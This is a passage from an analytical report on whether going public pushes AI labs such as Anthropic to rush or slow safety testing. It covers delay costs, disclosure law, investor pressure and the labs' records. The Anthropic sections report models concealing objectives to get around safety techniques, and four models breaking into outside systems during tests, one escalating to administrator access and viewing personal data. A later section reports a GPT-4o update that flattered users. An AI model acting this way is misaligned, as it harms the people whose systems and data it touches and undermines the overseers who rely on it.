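Protection from investor pressure lets whoever controls a company pursue their own plans, including moving faster. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to keep building data centres even when investors sell Meta's shares over its spending, as they did in October 2026. Anthropic's founders could use their control to give testers 90 more days, or to speed up development if they expect a lead to last for decades.

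### What a delay would cost Anthropic

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so its costs were about $15 billion. Even if it had earned no revenue that quarter and had not cut costs, it would have spent about 11% of the $131 billion it had before the IPO.

Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private share sale, after fees. Adding this to the earlier cash gives about $248 billion. The table shows what different losses of revenue would do to a quarter like the third, if costs stayed the same:

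| Revenue lost | Revenue, $ billion | Profit or loss, $ billion | Loss as share of $131 billion | Loss as share of $248 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.8 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 10% | 15.1 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 25% | 12.6 | −2.4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0 | −15.0 | 11.4% | 6.0% |

Delaying one model would cost much less than a quarter's revenue, because customers would keep paying for the existing models. Even if a delay cost Anthropic a quarter of its sales, the loss would use less than 1% of the company's cash after the IPO.

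These figures have some weaknesses. The margin, which comes from Bloomberg, is "adjusted", which usually means it leaves out some costs, such as pay in shares. That pay doesn't use cash, but a company can spend cash that doesn't immediately appear in its operating costs, such as advance payments for equipment.

Anthropic's costs are also rising. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, an average of nearly $18 billion a quarter. That alone is more than the third quarter's total costs, and it doesn't include most salaries. If a quarter in 2027 cost $25 billion and brought in no revenue, it would use about 10% of the $248 billion. Anthropic could still afford that once, but not repeatedly. The table also leaves out customers who move to a rival during the delay and don't come back.

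The IPO money is also more flexible than some of the funding it replaced. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of it, subject to conditions, and AMD's part depended on its chips being delivered and used. Anthropic now has that money whether or not it deploys more chips, so slowing down no longer puts the money at risk.

A delay could affect reported profit and the share price much more than cash. Losing 11% of revenue would wipe out the quarter's adjusted profit, and analysts might see this as a sign of trouble. At $88.91 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion, so a 5% fall would reduce its value by about $60 billion, 25 times the loss from a delay that cost a quarter of its sales. The founders' votes would protect their jobs, but employees' shares would still lose value.

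Sharma proposes that before boards approve a launch, they ask the chief financial officer how a 90-day delay would affect cash, financial guidance and pay, which computing bills would continue, and what the company would owe its customers. If managers would lose their bonuses, for example, the board could change the terms in advance so that nobody had a personal reason to object to a delay. Sharma also wants boards to say in advance who can order a pause, who can override it, and what happens to managers who ignore it. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release.

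The ninety-day delay is meant as a stress test, not a standard length. OpenAI might find it harder to withstand than Anthropic would, because OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter and still depends on new investors. OpenAI's safety committee has the clearer legal power to stop a launch, but using it during a funding round could jeopardize the company's next investment. Anthropic has the money to wait, but its testers rely more on the chief executive's agreement.

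## Can public markets make an AI lab more careful?

Public shareholders can push a lab to hurry, but a listing also gives outsiders ways to restrain it. A listed company must publish its risks, and investors can sell its shares if they think it is spending badly. Some of those investors also hold shares in thousands of other companies that a reckless lab could harm. The strongest evidence is for disclosure, and it comes from the mining industry.

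### Putting safety records in front of investors

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Congress added a section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section required mine owners registered with the SEC to include injuries and safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports, and to file a separate notice, on Form 8-K, whenever inspectors found an imminent danger.

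The federal mine safety agency already published all of this information on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could therefore isolate the effect of putting it where investors would see it, by comparing mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners didn't.

Safety improved at the affected mines relative to the others. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, in a study that included 151 SEC-registered owners. Without the per-hour measure, a mine could look safer just because inspectors came less often.

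Mines covered by the rule had 13% fewer injuries than they otherwise would have, but this improvement reduced productivity. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that productivity fell by 0.9% relative to mines outside the rule.

The researchers think the rule worked by making investors more aware of safety. When a problem appeared on Form 8-K as well as on the agency's website, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order, and funds specialising in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly.

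Legal liability may have helped too. Mondaq (2012) explains that the safety data count as "filed" with the SEC, so companies are liable for errors under securities law, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the reports. This gives both executives a good reason to read the injury data.

Journalists or inspectors may also have paid extra attention to the big listed owners after the 2010 disaster, and the comparison with other mines can't rule that out. The study doesn't show that listing makes mines safer, since it measures a new rule's effect on companies that already reported to the SEC. Gilje and Wittry found that coal mines became much less safe under listed ownership. The two results are consistent if managers neglect safety partly because shareholders can't see it, since a rule that lets shareholders see it should then reduce the neglect.

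AI labs have no equivalent of the mine inspectors' records. Inspectors apply the same rules at every mine, so an investor can quickly compare two companies' citations. No agency counts how often labs cut their tests short, and no SEC rule requires a table of AI incidents. A listed company must file an 8-K after a serious breach of its own computer systems, but that rule doesn't clearly cover what happens when its model breaks into someone else's.

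### What the law makes a listed lab disclose

Without a special rule like the one for mines, a lab's safety disclosures depend mainly on what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh both how likely they are and how much they would matter to the company. A 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic is clearly material. But suppose a faulty model costs other people $500 million and Anthropic pays only $5 million of that. The $5 million is trivial for a company worth $1.2 trillion, so Anthropic may not have to mention it.

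The penalty for misleading investors in an IPO can be large. Buyers can sue the company over a materially false prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can recover at most what the public paid for the shares, which was $93.5 billion in Anthropic's case, and they have to sue within three years of the offering. If Anthropic had played down a danger in its prospectus and that danger led to a disaster in 2030, investors would be too late to bring this kind of claim. They could still sue over the company's more recent reports, but they would usually have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

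The SEC doesn't vouch for any of these warnings. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Enforcement depends mostly on investors who lose money and sue.

A private lab such as OpenAI doesn't have to publish a prospectus. Fraud law forbids it from lying to its investors, but the lab chooses what to show them and can require them to keep it secret. However, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers, listed or not, to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a frontier lab. Going public therefore adds to disclosure duties a lab already has, and makes a misleading statement much more expensive.

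### Anthropic's warnings about its own models

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's. Much of it covers ordinary risks such as competition and computing contracts. But Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share this concern.

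Several of the warnings bear directly on safety testing:

- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports.
- The models write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to catch it.
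- Its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic concedes that its safeguards against misuse are incomplete and that people have got around them before.
- Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and check the matching safety measures.

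Anthropic also describes how four of its models got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A test environment that should have been offline had mistakenly been connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Afterwards Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and temporarily stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

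Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. The company had published an assessment of these incidents in September, while it was still private, and judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The IPO brought the incidents to the attention of more investors, but Anthropic had already made them public.

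Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve protection against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The prospectus also warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth. An investor who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the risk of delays, which gives the board some legal cover for ordering one.

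But Radar Digital points out that Anthropic didn't say when the delay happened, which model it affected or whether it changed a launch date. Outsiders can't tell from the delay how long the company usually waits, or whether it has become more or less willing to wait. A delay to prevent theft also protects Anthropic's own property, so it is weaker evidence of caution than a delay to prevent harm to other people.

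Critics dispute the common view that Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank. Mowshowitz argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the warnings are compared with those in other companies' prospectuses, next to which they are extreme, or with what Anthropic's own leaders have said, next to which they are mild. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, while the prospectus's main passage on the subject states that "concerns have been raised".

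Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company considers only AI's risks to its shareholders. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. The focus on shareholders follows from the legal test of materiality, which is about investors. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement" covering harm to everyone else. The mining study suggests that such a statement would work better inside the financial reports than on a separate website.

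A warning also doesn't commit a company to do anything about the risk. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", according to ABC News, but the words weren't legally binding. Similarly, if Anthropic warned that its safety measures might fall behind and then let that happen, investors would have little basis to sue.

### When liability makes a company say less

Liability for false statements can also discourage labs from making specific, useful ones. Suppose a lab publicly promises that testers will have at least six weeks with every model. If one model gets four weeks and its failure causes the share price to plunge, shareholders can point to a specific false statement. If the lab had written only that it takes safety seriously, a court would probably find this too vague for an investor to rely on.

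Saying nothing is often safer still. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company's silence breaks the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A lawyer advising a newly listed lab might therefore suggest publishing fewer details about its testing, even if the testing is good.

A lab that never talked about catastrophe would avoid some of the legal and political risks that Anthropic describes to investors. Anthropic warns them that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports. It also tells them that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

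Voluntary safety policies are probably the most at risk of being weakened, because labs can change them. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and issued five new versions of it between February and July 2026. If lawyers worry that a promise in such a policy could lead to a shareholder suit, the easiest response may be to weaken the promise.

Liability to shareholders didn't stop Google's parent company, Alphabet, from concealing a data exposure, but it later led the company to pay a settlement. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug had exposed the data of up to 500,000 users of its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosing it would attract regulators. The company kept quiet for months, while Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. The shares fell when a newspaper revealed the bug,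 and shareholders sued. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. That was little more than one day's profit for Alphabet, but a private company that hid a similar bug would have had no public shareholders to pay.

### What a share price can punish

Investors can also slow a lab by refusing to pay for its expansion. If they think it is building data centres that will never earn back their cost, they can sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new ones. Investors gave a warning of this kind in October 2026, when Meta's and SpaceX's shares fell. Investors in a private lab can also refuse to put in more money, as some of OpenAI's did that autumn, but only when the lab holds a funding round.

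A listing also makes it much easier to bet against a company by shorting its shares. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have a reason to look for problems that managers want to hide. If a short seller learned that a listed AI lab had skipped its tests, they could make money by publicizing it. In 2005 the SEC began an experiment that removed some limits on short selling for about 1,000 American companies and kept them for the rest. The finance researchers Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Jonathan Karpoff found in 2016 that the companies freed from these limits manipulated their earnings less while the experiment lasted. Later researchers have questioned several findings from this experiment, so the evidence is only suggestive.

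That works only if the discovery would lower the share price, and the price reflects harm to others only if the company will have to pay for it. Suppose skipping some tests adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost Anthropic $50 billion. Investors who understood the risk perfectly would take about 4 cents off each $88.91 share, however much the accident harmed everyone else. If launching earlier brought in an extra $1 billion of profit, the share price should still rise.

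Investors don't understand the risk perfectly. The range of dangers described in Anthropic's prospectus makes the company unusually hard for them to judge, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026). If investors priced in only a vague fear of disaster, careful and careless labs would suffer equally, and neither would have a reason to change.

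Insurers could in theory do better by inspecting labs and charging careless ones more. This would also help with private labs. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Insurers may therefore not insure the risks that matter most.

Investors may even value a lab less because it is careful. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. Demand for the IPO was strong, so there is little sign that this happened, but the discount could appear once the company gives up a large profit to benefit the public.

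### Owners who hold the whole market

The most ambitious argument for listing is that a lab's owners would then bear more of the harm it causes. In a 2020 article, the law professor Madison Condon argued that investors who own shares in nearly every listed company have a financial reason to reduce the damage those companies do to one another. Condon's main example is climate change. A large fund manager may gain if an oil company cuts its emissions, even if the company earns less, because the manager's other investments suffer less damage.

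Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and a lab can make $3 billion by skipping tests that would have prevented $20 billion of expected damage to other listed companies. If the lab skips the tests, the fund gains $150 million on its shares in the lab but loses an expected $1 billion on its other shares, so it should want the lab to run them. A founder who owns 5% of the lab and nothing else would also gain $150 million, but would bear none of the other companies' losses.

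Index funds own a broad share of the economy because they buy whatever is in their index. A private lab has few such owners, and the venture funds or chip suppliers that invest in it own much less of the wider economy. When Anthropic or OpenAI joins the main indexes, millions of people with ordinary pensions will own a small piece of it, along with pieces of the banks and power companies that a cyberattack could damage.

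Diversified owners don't bear all the harm an AI lab could cause. Deaths, damage to public services and losses in countries with few listed companies hardly affect an index fund's returns. The fund also owns chipmakers and cloud providers that profit when labs build quickly. If slowing one lab for more testing reduced the value of those suppliers by more than it saved the fund's other holdings, even a fund that owned the whole market would earn more if the lab moved quickly.

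Fund managers also have little reason of their own to act. In the example, insisting on the tests would save the fund $850 million. At a fee of 0.05% a year, that would add about $425,000 to the manager's annual income, which wouldn't pay for many experts on AI testing. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in 2019 that, for this reason, index fund managers spend too little on supervising companies and defer too much to executives. The law professor Roberto Tallarita added that a manager runs many funds and owes a duty to each. Slowing a lab down to benefit investors in the manager's broader funds would hurt investors in its technology fund.

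Some evidence suggests that large index fund managers sometimes act on companies' emissions. In 2021 José Azar and colleagues studied the three largest, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They found that the three focused their private talks with companies on large emitters, and that emissions tended to fall afterwards at companies where the three owned more. This doesn't prove that the talks caused the cuts.

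Large asset managers have become less willing to support shareholders' environmental and social proposals. BlackRock supported 47% of them in its 2021 voting year and about 4% in 2024. Vanguard supported none of the 400 or so it considered in the United States in 2024. That November, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of illegally working together to reduce coal production. A manager that pushed several AI labs at once to slow down could face a similar accusation.

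### Votes on AI

Shareholders have begun to vote on AI, mostly on whether companies should publish more about it. In 2024 the labour federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. The proposals won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for first-time proposals that the boards opposed.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked companies about the data they used to train AI. Its proposal at Microsoft won about 36% of the vote in December 2024, and Apple's shareholders rejected a similar proposal in February 2025. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders also rejected a request for a report on how well the company prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud services.

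None of these proposals called for a company to test a model for longer, and the rules make such a request difficult. Companies can exclude proposals about their ordinary business, which would probably include launch dates. Even a proposal that wins a majority is usually only advisory. Still, a report on testing would give investors something to compare, and the mining study suggests that this alone can change what managers do.

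Getting shareholder proposals onto the ballot became harder just as AI labs were preparing to list. In November 2025 the SEC's staff said they would stop reviewing most company requests to exclude proposals until the end of September 2026. A company could then leave out a proposal if it stated that it had a reasonable basis for doing so. Two years earlier, the staff had refused to let Apple exclude the AFL-CIO's proposal.

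Founder control weakens shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes that wins 20% of the total has won half of the votes he doesn't control. At Anthropic, the shares sold in the IPO carry only about 7% of the general vote, and the founders can defeat any proposal on their own. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares in the IPO must hold them for a year before submitting a proposal, and someone with $2,000 of shares must hold them for three years. IPO buyers therefore can't put a question about safety testing on Anthropic's ballot until its 2028 annual meeting, unless the company holds its 2027 meeting very late in the year.

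## What have the labs done before and after listing?

The best-documented cases of rushed safety testing at a frontier lab come from OpenAI, which has never been listed. Private ownership doesn't guarantee long tests, so a listed lab that rushes its tests may be rushing them no more than its private rivals do.

### Testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had days to test OpenAI's new models, where they once had months. It cited eight people familiar with the testing. One person who worked on GPT-4, released in 2023, recalled having six months to test it and said some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. Some testers of o3, released in April 2025, had less than a week. The sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

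The report measures testing time directly, which almost no other public document does. But its sources were anonymous, and the hours people spend testing a model are a poor measure of thoroughness once software runs many of the tests.

In July 2024, The Washington Post had reported similar time pressure at OpenAI. The safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o, and managers planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The company said it hadn't cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

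In a third case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's own review found that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Managers launched the update anyway because users in a trial had liked it, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Even though OpenAI had no share price to protect, its managers put a visible measure of success ahead of a vague warning from testers, much as Stein's model would predict.

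Investors may still have played a part, since OpenAI had agreed its $40 billion funding round with SoftBank only weeks earlier. Pressure from rivals is an equally good explanation. In December 2025, after Google, a listed company, pulled ahead with Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, which was still private. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model.

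### Alphabet's launches

Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On 8 February 2023, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by 7.7%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. An advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, had included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Microsoft had demonstrated a search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before the fall, so investors may have been reacting to the mistake, the fear that Google had fallen behind, or both.

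Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later. Bloomberg reported that employees had criticised the chatbot harshly in internal tests, and that a manager responsible for Google's AI principles had overruled colleagues who said it wasn't ready. The manager disputed that account. The code red came before the fall in the share price, so the fall can't have started the hurry, though it may have added to it.

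Investors also punished a careless launch. In February 2024 Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google stopped it from generating images of people on 22 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday. The feature stayed off for about six months. Investors can punish this kind of failure because anyone can see it within hours. If a lab failed to test whether its model could help with cyberattacks, the omission would not be visible in the same way.

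Google was slow to publish safety information in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report of its own, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 in July. Of these three companies, one was listed, OpenAI was controlled by the nonprofit that later became the OpenAI Foundation, and xAI belonged to Elon Musk and private investors, so ownership can't explain why all three had missing or late reports. A late report also doesn't prove that testing was short.

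### How investors have reacted to spending

Investors' reactions to AI spending have changed from one year to the next, and Meta has had the roughest ride.

| Date | Announcement | Share price the next day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Meta plans higher spending as profits fall | Down 25% |
| February 2023 | Meta cuts its 2023 capital spending plan to $30–33 billion | Up 23% |
| April 2024 | Meta raises its 2024 plan to $35–40 billion | Down 11% |
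| October 2025 | Meta raises its 2025 plan to $70–72 billion | Down 11% |
| October 2025 | Alphabet raises its 2025 plan to $91–93 billion | Up 2.5% |
| January 2026 | Meta plans $115–135 billion for 2026 | Up 10% |
| October 2026 | Meta raises the bottom of its 2026 range to $135 billion | Down 7% |

Each announcement came with other news, such as sales forecasts and tax charges, so the table can't isolate the effect of spending. Still, investors have no fixed preference for building fast or slowly. They were more willing to pay for data centres when current sales were strong, or when a company could rent the computing power to customers, as Alphabet's cloud business does.

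Meta slowed its spending only once, after its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Capital spending fell from $32 billion that year to $28 billion in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes and could have ignored the shareholders, but he called 2023 the "year of efficiency" and cut about 21,000 jobs. Late that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. That fits the prediction that managers under pressure cut work that investors can't see, although Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible development.

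Meta increased its spending after the later falls in its share price, in April 2024 and October 2025. Its capital spending reached $72 billion in 2025. Only a very large or prolonged fall in the share price therefore seems to slow spending at a founder-controlled company.

### xAI, Zhipu and MiniMax

xAI's safety record was already poor when it was private. In February 2025 it published a draft of its safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but it missed its own deadline and finished the document in August. It launched Grok 4 in July with no safety report, and researchers at rival labs called this reckless. The model card followed in August.

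xAI was spending heavily before the listing too. Bloomberg reported that it used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025. SpaceX, its owner since February 2026, planned capital spending of up to $88 billion for 2026, but that figure also covers rockets and satellites. SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price about a month after the IPO, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. SpaceX still had its large spending plan in October. Musk's control may explain why, or investors' doubts may not have lasted long enough to matter.

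Release dates before and after listing can be compared more cleanly for the two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, because each listed as an independent company. Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax's a day later.

| Lab | Gaps between last three main releases before listing | Gap to first main release after listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | 9 weeks (GLM-4.5 to GLM-4.6), 12 weeks (GLM-4.6 to GLM-4.7) | 7 weeks (GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, February 2026) |
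| MiniMax | 19 weeks (M1 to M2), 8 weeks (M2 to M2.1) | 7 weeks (M2.1 to M2.5, February 2026) |

Both labs released their next model sooner than before, but listing probably wasn't the reason. GLM-5 and M2.5 came out about five weeks after the IPOs, so the labs must have done much of the work while they were still private. Chinese companies also like to launch products just before the Lunar New Year holiday, which began in mid-February. ByteDance, which is private, and Alibaba, which has been listed for years, both released models within days of GLM-5 and M2.5.

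Listing did change how much money Zhipu could raise. It spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2025, roughly eight times its revenue. Its IPO raised only about HK$4.3 billion, but six months later it sought about seven times as much in another share sale. Zhipu resembles the gas drillers that went public because they needed capital. The money could speed up its model development in 2027 even if its managers are not short-termist.

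There is less to compare on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu an F in its safety index in July 2025 and a D in December, shortly before Zhipu's IPO. The grade may have risen because Zhipu wanted to look respectable to investors, because its practices changed, or because the institute changed how it scored companies.

### Anthropic in the year before its IPO

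Anthropic weakened one of its best-known safety promises nine months before it listed. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, said it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic's leaders argued that a pause by one company would achieve little while its rivals carried on. That competitive argument would also apply to a private company with patient owners. But by December 2025 Anthropic had reportedly hired lawyers to prepare for an IPO, so the prospect of selling shares may also have influenced the decision.

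In April Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, because it judged the model too good at hacking to release widely. In June it launched a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The limited release lost Anthropic sales only months before an IPO, when managers in Stein's model would most want higher revenue, although scarce computing power may have made limiting access more attractive.

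Anthropic also published incident reports in the months before its listing. In September it released its assessment of the hacking incidents. In October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. The October report came out less than three weeks before the company made its prospectus public, an awkward time for bad news. However, a company about to sell shares also has a strong legal reason to disclose problems first, so the timing isn't proof of unusual candour.

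Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because AI was helping with the work, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Almost all of this speedup happened while Anthropic was private. If its models improve even faster in 2027, AI's help with research will be an obvious alternative to listing as the explanation.

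Anthropic's sales growth slowed before its IPO. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to an AOL report cited in *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary by AiSeek. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%. Such a slowdown gives managers a reason to release the next model sooner.

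### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price three trading days after their debut, and were at a record high ten days after that.

| Date (2026) | Closing price | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.00 | First day of trading |
| 20 November | $88.91 | |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the offer price |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Last close before news of the training delay |
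| 30 November | $106.45 | Dario Amodei announces the delay |
| 3 December | About $121 | Record close |

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the price fell as low as $75.61 during the session on 24 November. The week's low was $73.85. Much of the fall had little to do with Anthropic. A wider sell-off had just taken the S&P 500 and the Dow into a correction, a drop of at least 10% from their peaks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Investors were also worried about the cost of computing power and rising interest rates.

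The fall showed managers and staff how much a low share price can cost them. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. If that excludes the founders' shares, the average employee holds about $44 million and loses more than $4 million on paper when the price falls 10%. Dina reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the IPO, but that was only about 1.4% of what each owned.

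On 30 November, as the shares were recovering, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it.

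Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. That is about 2% of the workforce but a larger share of the people who build new models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is developing models twice as fast as a year ago, a six-week delay now loses it as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

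This is the most important evidence so far about a newly listed lab, and it counts against the prediction that listing makes labs hurry. The evidence has three weaknesses.

The decision to delay may predate the listing. The prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month to guard against model theft. Security was also one of the two reasons Amodei gave for the delay announced on 30 November. The other was alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. If both statements describe the same delay, the company ordered it while still private and only extended or announced it after listing.

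The delay also costs Anthropic no revenue this quarter, because its existing models stay on sale and the next one would not have earned revenue until well into 2027. A manager worried about the 2026 results, which will come out just before the largest release of locked-up shares, has no reason to object. Holding back a finished model would be a much harder test, because the company would lose near-term revenue.

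Finally, the announcement about pretraining was public, while the two theories of short-termism predict cuts in care that investors can't observe. The announcement doesn't show how long testers get with the models that Anthropic is about to release.

### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. There are better explanations for most of the rise than that investors like caution.

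MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy. AiSeek also relays a New York Post report that investors expected the company to announce a way of breaking a powerful form of encryption. The shares had also risen by more than 10% in the previous session, before anyone outside the company knew of the delay. The reports by Constantin and ABC News appeared after the market closed, although some traders may have read Amodei's essay earlier.

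The following days are more informative because everyone knew about the delay by then. On 1 December the shares rose by about another 4%, judging from prices in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026). On 3 December they rose 8.3% to a record close (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高*, 2026). *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (第一财经, 2026) reports that they reached $124.08 on 4 December, on course for a seventh straight daily gain, and that the company was due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Joining the index will require more index funds to buy the shares.

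Index buying and hopes about encryption could have hidden a small negative reaction. But if investors had thought the delay would seriously damage Anthropic, the shares would probably have fallen on at least one of those days. This gives managers some evidence that a delay doesn't always make the share price fall sharply.

### What the critics say

Some people who work on AI safety had turned against Anthropic before it listed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On the day of the IPO, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

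Former employees also told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. These complaints centre on growth and the race with rivals, both of which began long before the IPO. Critics' warnings about listing itself are mostly predictions. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who has written about index funds, told NPR that a safety decision that hurts profits will move the share price and lead investors to pressure the company.

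An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals compete on safety too. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to spend as long as necessary on training and release, and said the company would not give in to business or political pressure. That promise is useful mainly because people can later compare it with what Anthropic does.

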